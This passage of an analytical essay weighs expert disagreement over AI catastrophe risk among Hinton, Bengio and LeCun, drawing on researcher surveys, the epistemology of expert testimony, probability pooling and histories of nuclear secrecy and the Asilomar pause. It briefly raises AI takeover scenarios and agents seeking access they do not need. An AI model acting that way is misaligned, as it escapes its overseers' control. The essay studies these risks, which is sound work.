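Bengio does best by this standard. He listed the main objections to his view, answered them in writing and conceded several points. LeCun answers the fear of a takeover with a specific design, but his comparison with jet engines doesn't address Bengio's point about irreversible failures. Hinton has no good argument for a risk of 10 percent rather than 1 percent. However, Bengio also defends the easiest claim of the three, that nobody can rule a catastrophe out, so his success in argument doesn't show that a catastrophe is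 likely.

### What the wider field thinks

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading journals and conferences, about 15 percent of those invited. One version of a question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

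AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and it analyzed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

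People often misreport this result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as a 10 percent chance "that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered people surviving but permanently losing power, so the respondents' estimate for extinction alone could be much lower.

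A response rate of 10 percent leaves room for bias, since worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI's future. Suppose they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If w is the share of all the invited researchers who would put the chance at 10 percent or more, then

2w / (2w + 1 − w) = 0.51,

which gives w ≈ 0.34. About a third of the invited researchers would still hold that view. Even if worried researchers were five times as likely to reply, the share would be about 17 percent. So the survey can't establish that half the field is this worried, but it would take an extreme bias to make such worry rare.

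Selection can distort results much more when people choose to attend an event about the danger. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent before the discussion. The organizers had also changed the question slightly, and the audience answered more than two years after the researchers did.

AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would cause explosive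 growth. One reason to listen to company researchers is that they see unreleased models, though they also have more to gain if people believe those models are powerful.

Wording can change survey answers a great deal. The 2024 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about the year machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. It's hard to see how machines could outperform people at all tasks 56 years before they could do all jobs, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Researchers who answer so inconsistently about dates may not have firm views about extinction either.

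Many of the survey percentages may be guesses that respondents made on the spot. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A person who really believed in a 10 percent chance of losing everything would probably mention it first, although the samples differ and someone can think extinction possible but worry more about something else. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 results. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made people underrate her methods.

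Researchers as a group don't side consistently with any one of the three men. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, as Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52 percent thought human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, as LeCun does. But 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, a view much closer to Hinton's and Bengio's. The survey is weak and its sample small, but a different survey in 2025, reported in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found the same combination. Only 27 percent of its respondents thought existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists, while 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

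### When agreement counts as evidence

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement is worth something only if it is at least partly independent of the first expert's opinion. Let H be the hypothesis that AI poses a serious danger, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another does too. Together, the two opinions multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

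Suppose the first expert would believe a hypothesis H 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. Learning that this expert believes H doubles the odds that H is true. A second expert who is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently doubles them again. But if the second expert agrees with the first 90 percent of the time whether or not H is true, the agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, and so adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, where an outsider can't judge whether the guru is right by counting the followers.

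AI researchers read the same papers and train in one another's laboratories. Some of those who answered in 2023 and 2024 had probably become worried because they trusted Hinton or Bengio, so treating their answers as independent confirmation would count the same two opinions again.

Earlier evidence shows that this can't be the whole explanation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against superintelligence, cites a 2022 survey in which 48 percent of 738 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Neither Hinton nor Bengio had raised a public alarm by then, so the respondents weren't following them, though they may have been following earlier writers such as Russell and Bostrom.

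Agreement on LeCun's side is also hard to weigh, because researchers who dismiss the danger may have reached that view on their own, or they may have picked up their profession's usual attitude, as Bengio says he did before 2023.

### Whether inventing a method makes someone an expert on its effects

The three men's prizes don't help an outsider choose between them, because the juries honored their inventions, not their forecasts. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. No examiners certify people to forecast an AI catastrophe. The governments behind the International AI Safety Report came closest to doing so when Bengio became its chair, but politicians aren't experts on the subject.

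Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun meet that definition for neural networks, and their expertise bears on some of their disagreements. They know a great deal about why training produces behavior that nobody programmed, but they have no special knowledge of whether China and the United States would keep a treaty, how quickly hospitals adopt software or how easily a virus spreads.

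The last of these matters because warnings about extinction often involve an engineered disease. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making one to building a Lego model without instructions. He says the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and the model collapses if one piece is out of place. Otherwise, he says, designing drugs would be very easy. Xing's argument doesn't rule out a disaster, because a more capable AI might supply the instructions, but it rests on knowledge that none of the three founders has.

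Bengio writes that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments, but that the question of catastrophic AI risk calls for reasoning more like that of social scientists. He and Hinton are therefore working outside the methods that made them famous when they forecast a catastrophe, as is LeCun when he dismisses one.

Specialists in AI safety have studied the question more directly, but few people would take up that work unless they were worried. Field found that his most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, while the least worried knew least about AI safety research. An outsider who wants both kinds of knowledge will have to consult more than one kind of expert.

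### Who pays them

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap could arise without anyone lying, because companies may fund the drugs that already look promising, and people who want a result may design studies that favor it.

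LeCun worked for Meta for 12 years. Meta gave away its models' weights, and strict rules on doing so would have hurt the company, so it had an interest in his view that open models were safe. But when he said that LLMs were a dead end, he was contradicting a strategy on which Meta was spending billions. Judged by interests alone, his opinion of LLMs therefore deserved more trust than his opinion of open models. That changed when he founded AMI Labs, because he now gains if investors give up on LLMs.

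Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small company, and worked there for a decade. He had less reason to protect Google after he left, but he was also an early investor in Cohere, the language model company that Aidan Gomez co-founded, and said in May 2023 that he would keep the investment. How much of either company he still owns is not publicly known. A slowdown in AI development would probably reduce the value of such shares, so his warnings would go against his financial interest, unless new rules mainly hurt the companies' rivals.

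Bengio's institute, LawZero, depends on funders who take the danger seriously. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who has long funded work on AI risk, and governments have since promised far more. If Bengio announced that he had been wrong, much of that money would be hard to justify. But he began warning people two years before he founded LawZero, so its funding can't explain why he changed his mind, though it could make changing back harder.

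In September 2026 Hinton told NDTV Profit that Jensen Huang had a large financial interest in denying the risk because he wanted to sell more chips. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to executives whose warnings Hinton welcomes, since fear of a powerful product can also help sell it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more consistent, saying in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory paid her.

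Experts can have an interest in protecting their reputations as well as in making money. All three men are publicly known for their positions, and each would find it embarrassing to reverse himself. Hinton and Bengio have already changed their positions once, which is some evidence that they can, although their new views have also brought them a larger audience than ever.

### Comforting beliefs on both sides

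Bengio thinks his colleagues resist his conclusion partly because they want to believe their work does good, which is also why he once resisted it. He writes that this belief gives researchers the energy to continue, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments. He adds that confirmation bias and self-serving bias affect both sides.

People who reject the warnings have a similar explanation for why others issue them. LeCun attributes the warnings to paranoia. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to predictions of extinction that are too vague to prove or disprove. She told Scripps News that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A warning can also flatter the person who gives it, since an inventor who fears that his invention will end the world is implying that it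 is the most important invention in history.

Neither explanation helps an outsider much. Mizrahi concludes in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, intelligence protects neither Hinton nor LeCun, and accusations of bias cancel out unless someone can show that one of them ignored particular evidence.

Khlaaf's demand for testable claims is more useful. A prediction that AI will kill everyone at some unspecified time can't be proven wrong, but Hinton and Bengio's theory also has implications that researchers can check sooner, for example by testing whether agents seek access they don't need. Khlaaf's standard applies to skeptics as well, since the claim that AI will never threaten humanity is no easier to test than the claim that it will.

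### What their records can tell

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a layperson. His example is an astronomer's prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a certain day in 2130. Only specialists can check the prediction now, but on that day anyone in the city can see whether it was right. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

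All three men passed a test like this when neural networks succeeded, but their record since then is mixed. LeCun underestimated what LLMs would learn from text, and Hinton overestimated how quickly deep learning would change work. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists a decade later. These errors suggest giving less weight to LeCun's claims about what a model can't do and to Hinton's claims about how soon a new ability will transform the world.

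Neither man has a track record of predicting human extinction, and nobody can acquire one. No one would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction that came true, and humanity's survival wouldn't show that a forecast of a 10 percent risk was wrong, because a risk of that size usually passes without disaster.

### Why longer discussion might not settle it

To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the research conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. The respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own.

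People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the research.

His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental subgoals and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of the idea, but 21 percent is actually the share who knew it well or fairly well. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

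LeCun argued about instrumental subgoals with Russell and Bengio on Facebook in 2019, so lack of reading certainly doesn't explain his position. He doesn't fit either of Field's clusters, because he doesn't think of future AI as a mere tool but still expects people to control it. He wants to build machines that plan and act.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much more demanding test. In its 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting together. Most of the worried group were specialists in AI or its risks, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting things like elections and economic growth.

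At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent, so the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

The institute found that the groups disagreed largely because they had different general views of how the world changes, and it saw little sign that they had misunderstood each other. The skeptics wanted very strong evidence before believing in a sudden break with history, whereas the worried group thought that machines more intelligent than people would be such a break. The gap narrowed when the participants considered the next thousand years, with the skeptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 30 percent and the worried group at about 40 percent. Much of their disagreement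 about the risk by 2100 was therefore about how fast things would happen.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for the arrival of powerful AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives this century. The 2024 study surveyed different people, so this agreement on dates doesn't show that the 2024 participants would now agree about catastrophe.

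The 2024 study had only 22 participants, so it can't represent the whole profession. But it gives some reason to doubt that Hinton and LeCun would agree if they talked for long enough.

### Whether they should meet in the middle

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each calculate what one person owes when a restaurant bill is split evenly. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Each should become less confident in their answer, even though neither has found a mistake. Christensen and others conclude that peers who disagree should move toward each other's views. Their opponents say that a person who has reasoned correctly shouldn't have to give way to someone who hasn't.

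Hinton follows Christensen's advice. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he thinks the risk "is more than 50 percent", but that he usually gives 10 to 20 percent because other people he respects think the danger is smaller. Bengio also recommends taking account of every view consistent with facts and logic, including those one disagrees with. LeCun expresses "zero concerns" about extinction, with no visible allowance for the possibility that his two old friends are right.

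Averaging experts' estimates can mislead if some experts have already adjusted theirs toward their colleagues' views. Suppose one expert privately believes the risk is 50 percent and another believes it is 0.01 percent. Their average is about 25 percent. If the first expert has already come down to 15 percent out of respect for skeptics, the average of the stated figures falls to about 7.5 percent. The skeptics' views are then counted twice, which gives more influence to the expert who refused to compromise. Surveys would be more useful if they asked experts for their own estimate as well as the one they hold after listening to others.

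LeCun's actual estimate is also unclear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at 0 percent, citing a collection of estimates kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Field cites a 2023 post by LeCun for a figure below 1 percent. A figure of 0.01 percent also circulates online, but there is no good evidence that he gave it, so it is best treated as an example of a very low estimate.

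The choice of averaging method can matter as much as the estimates. Take 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range, and 0.01 percent. Simple averaging gives

(15 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 7.5 percent.

The other common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 15 percent chance means odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. A 0.01 percent chance means odds of about 0.0001. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

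√(0.176 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0042.

Converting this back into a probability gives 0.0042/1.0042, or about 0.4 percent. That is one-eighteenth of the simple average of the same two opinions.

| Skeptic's estimate | Simple average with 15 percent | Geometric mean of odds with 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 7.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 0 percent | 7.5 percent | 0 percent |

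The simple average barely changes if the skeptic's estimate is zero rather than 1 percent. It makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two experts is right about how the world works but can't tell which. The geometric mean treats the estimates more like two imperfect readings from the same instrument, and extremely confident estimates influence it heavily. If the skeptic's estimate is exactly zero, the result is zero, whatever anyone else thinks. That is a good reason not to use the method with off-the-cuff numbers, or with a figure for LeCun that he may never have given.

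### Why a pooled number can't settle policy

Experts' risk estimates often refer to different events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two figures would not give an estimate of either risk. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating such estimates.

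Averaging also leaves out people who decline to guess, though theirs may be the most reasonable answer. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the chance was low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

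Many forecasts also depend on what governments do. An expert may give a low figure because she expects strict regulation. If ministers then decide from that figure that they don't need to regulate, they remove the reason it was low. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the opposite danger, that people will take high figures to mean nothing can be done and give up. Separate estimates for a world with strict controls and a world without them would be more useful to a minister than any average.

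Even a well-made estimate supplies only p in the earlier test for precautions, which compares p × r × L with C. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk to eight billion people. It would save an expected 60 million lives if the risk is 7.5 percent, and about 3 million if it is 0.4 percent. If the policy were a long halt to AI research that caused 20 million deaths by delaying new medicines, it would pass at 7.5 percent but fail at 0.4 percent. Independent safety tests that cost a few billion dollars would pass at both, provided they really removed that much risk. The estimate doesn't settle whether they would, or whether today's patients should be harmed to protect everyone else.

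An estimate of the chance of catastrophe does little on its own to settle what should be done about AI. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent, and Portfolio reports that 72 percent of them wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower pace, 34 percent chose a faster pace and 29 percent chose the current pace.

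## How united the physicists and the Asilomar biologists were

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and even about whether its development should speed up or slow down. People alarmed by this sometimes contrast them with the nuclear physicists of the 1940s and the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, who supposedly agreed among themselves and then persuaded everyone else.

The physicists and the biologists both argued a great deal among themselves. Physicists failed to agree on secrecy in 1939, then achieved it in 1940, though some still disliked it. In 1949 a government committee of eminent scientists opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead. The biologists came closer to unity, but two of the eleven who had called for a pause voted against the agreement that ended it.

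### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard started worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew how to make one. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article in Physics Today. Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

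In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons. If it releases ν neutrons, and a fraction f of them go on to split other atoms, each fission causes

k = ν × f

further fissions, and the reaction grows if k is greater than 1. With two neutrons per fission, more than half of them have to split another atom. With 3.5, about 29 percent is enough. The value of ν was therefore well worth hiding.

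Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist. In his recollections, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that physicists should publish nothing on the subject if a chain reaction turned out to be possible. The letter, which survives in their correspondence, is much vaguer. Szilard wrote that physicists in New York had discussed restricting publication without reaching a definite conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that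 fission releases neutrons.

By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold the Columbia results. Fermi hated the idea but said he would accept the majority's decision, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. When he saw the French article, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold his results too, because otherwise the Americans could read his work while he could not read theirs.

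On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised to help.

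Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, went along with the plan but had little faith in it. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought physicists would find it very hard to keep important results from military experts. He drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing, but according to Weart, he apparently did not mail it immediately.

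Joliot rejected the plan within about a week. In his first cable, he said the plan was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work. The news service had confused two kinds of neutron emission, and the Washington group's finding was harmless. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but Joliot's cable is better evidence.

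Joliot also had other reasons for refusing. He believed in open science, he expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs, and his group needed to publish first to raise money for that work. He also could not believe that every laboratory would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart suggests that he might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to him. The physicists' disunity therefore probably did some harm in 1939, although Joliot might have refused even if they had been united.

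On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the article set off official research programs in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

### How censorship succeeded in 1940

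After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans continued. Szilard asked a US government committee on uranium to impose secrecy. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof. He recognized that withholding work was a sacrifice for young physicists without a reputation, and proposed paying them extra.

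One especially important measurement was of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium, and Fermi and Anderson found that carbon could do this while absorbing very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, finally asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the episode partly answers Bohr's doubts, because keeping one number secret was valuable even though everyone knew the general idea.

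Voluntary secrecy was incomplete. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper on how to make the element later named plutonium, though he did not know that this was the easiest route to a bomb. On 15 June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they had not noticed its connection to fission.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin closed most of the gaps. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, where he argued for censorship and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to scientific journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a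 note acknowledging their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

Physicists had not settled their argument about openness. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Breit had also made secrecy easier to accept by protecting each author's claim to a discovery, and he needed a few editors to cooperate rather than every physicist. Nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of John Tate of the *Physical Review*.

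The agreement did not outlast the war. Szilard and Teller both later argued for open publication, and the Manhattan Project scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The physicists also had not agreed to stop their research, and many of those who kept fission secret went on to build the bomb as fast as they could. Their secrecy in 1940 was therefore more like keeping a model's weights secret than pausing AI development.

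### Bohr's appeals to Churchill, Roosevelt and the United Nations

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned how far the British and Americans had got with the bomb. He expected the Soviet Union to build one too, and thought only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. He wanted Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, without sharing technical details, and to propose joint control.

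Bohr met Churchill in London on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent much of the short meeting arguing with his scientific adviser, Lindemann, who was by then Lord Cherwell. Bohr, who spoke softly and at length, never managed to explain his idea, and said afterward that he and Churchill had not spoken the same language.

Roosevelt was friendlier. He talked with Bohr for more than an hour on 26 August and seemed to him to agree that an approach to Stalin was worth trying. But in September, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and rejected the proposal. They also agreed to have Bohr investigated to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Stalin already knew more about the project than the two leaders realized, because spies inside it were sending him information.

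Bohr tried again on 9 June 1950 with an open letter to the United Nations. He called for an "open world" in which countries would exchange knowledge freely and let one another see what they were doing. North Korea invaded South Korea 16 days later, and governments largely ignored the letter.

Opposition from other physicists does not explain Bohr's failure, because hardly any of them knew about his proposal in 1944, and secrecy kept those who did from debating it in public. His Nobel Prize and reputation got him meetings with Roosevelt and Churchill. But he was asking them to give up what they saw as a decisive advantage based on a judgment about Stalin, and physics gave him no special authority on that. He was right that the Soviet Union would soon have a bomb, but whether Stalin would have accepted international control is still unknown.

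### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then considered whether to speed up development of the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a much more powerful weapon. Existing bombs released energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use one of these bombs to ignite deuterium, whose atoms release energy when they fuse. Its makers could increase its power by adding more deuterium.

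The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight who attended opposed an all-out program to build one (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

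Some of their reasons were military. They were told to consider a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs, but it would damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy E, so the area A follows

A ∝ E^(2/3).

A bomb with a thousand times the energy has ten times the damage radius and destroys a hundred times the area. The committee therefore could not say whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs, of which the United States already had many.

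Their other reasons were moral. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to refuse to build it and also invite other countries to promise the same. They thought that if anyone broke the promise, instruments would probably detect the weapon being tested, and the United States could retaliate with the bombs it already had.

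Teller and Lawrence campaigned for the Super. Teller had written to Fermi in 1945 that they could delay such a weapon by some years but not prevent it, if it was possible. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum for Truman, that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that equally distinguished people opposed it. Three of the five commissioners advised against the Super. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to build the weapon if that failed and the military agreed.

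Dean thought that renouncing the Super could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Oppenheimer's group had already argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from pursuing their own. People who debate a slowdown in AI make much the same arguments about China. Neither claim is a matter of physics. Henry Smyth, a physicist and one of the commissioners who opposed the Super, doubted that even the wisest person could predict such things.

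Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York later judged that the committee had been basically right, a judgment that depends on a guess about what Stalin would have done if Truman had held back.

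The committee was also less united than it seemed. Its ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but he had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the country should refrain from developing the hydrogen bomb. At the 1954 hearing that led to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance, the government's lawyer pressed him about his claim of "surprising unanimity", as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports. Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the whole program, not just a crash effort.

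Complete unity might still have made a difference. The commissioners told Truman that an all-out program would need the support of the scientific community. If nearly every qualified physicist had refused to work on the Super, Truman could not have built it quickly. But he needed only enough physicists, and Teller and Lawrence made sure he had them. Bengio's appeal to safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies faces the same difficulty, since the companies can manage with the people who stay.

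### The letter that paused experiments

The biologists were more successful, partly because they began by stopping their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In June a younger biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that *E. coli* lives in people. Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed that part of the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, a few months after the Asilomar conference.

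Within two years the technique had become much easier. Researchers in California found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to join genes from different plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, which copied it each time a cell divided. DNA joined this way is called recombinant DNA. Boyer described the method at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

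In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viruses. The signatories asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

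Eleven people signed the letter, which appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The signers included Boyer and Cohen, as well as James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and David Baltimore, who won a Nobel Prize the following year. Many scientists protested. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut bacteria, complained that the statement was pompous, while Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions. Everyone still observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' attempt of 1939, though the physicists had tried to stop only publication.

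Scientists could obey the pause without agreeing with Berg. It was temporary, it covered a small part of molecular biology, and anyone who ignored it would have had to explain why to colleagues who would later judge their papers and grant applications. The people who asked for the pause were also giving up experiments they were unusually well placed to do. Most supporters of an AI pause do not train the largest models, so they are mainly asking other people to stop.

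### What the biologists voted for at Asilomar

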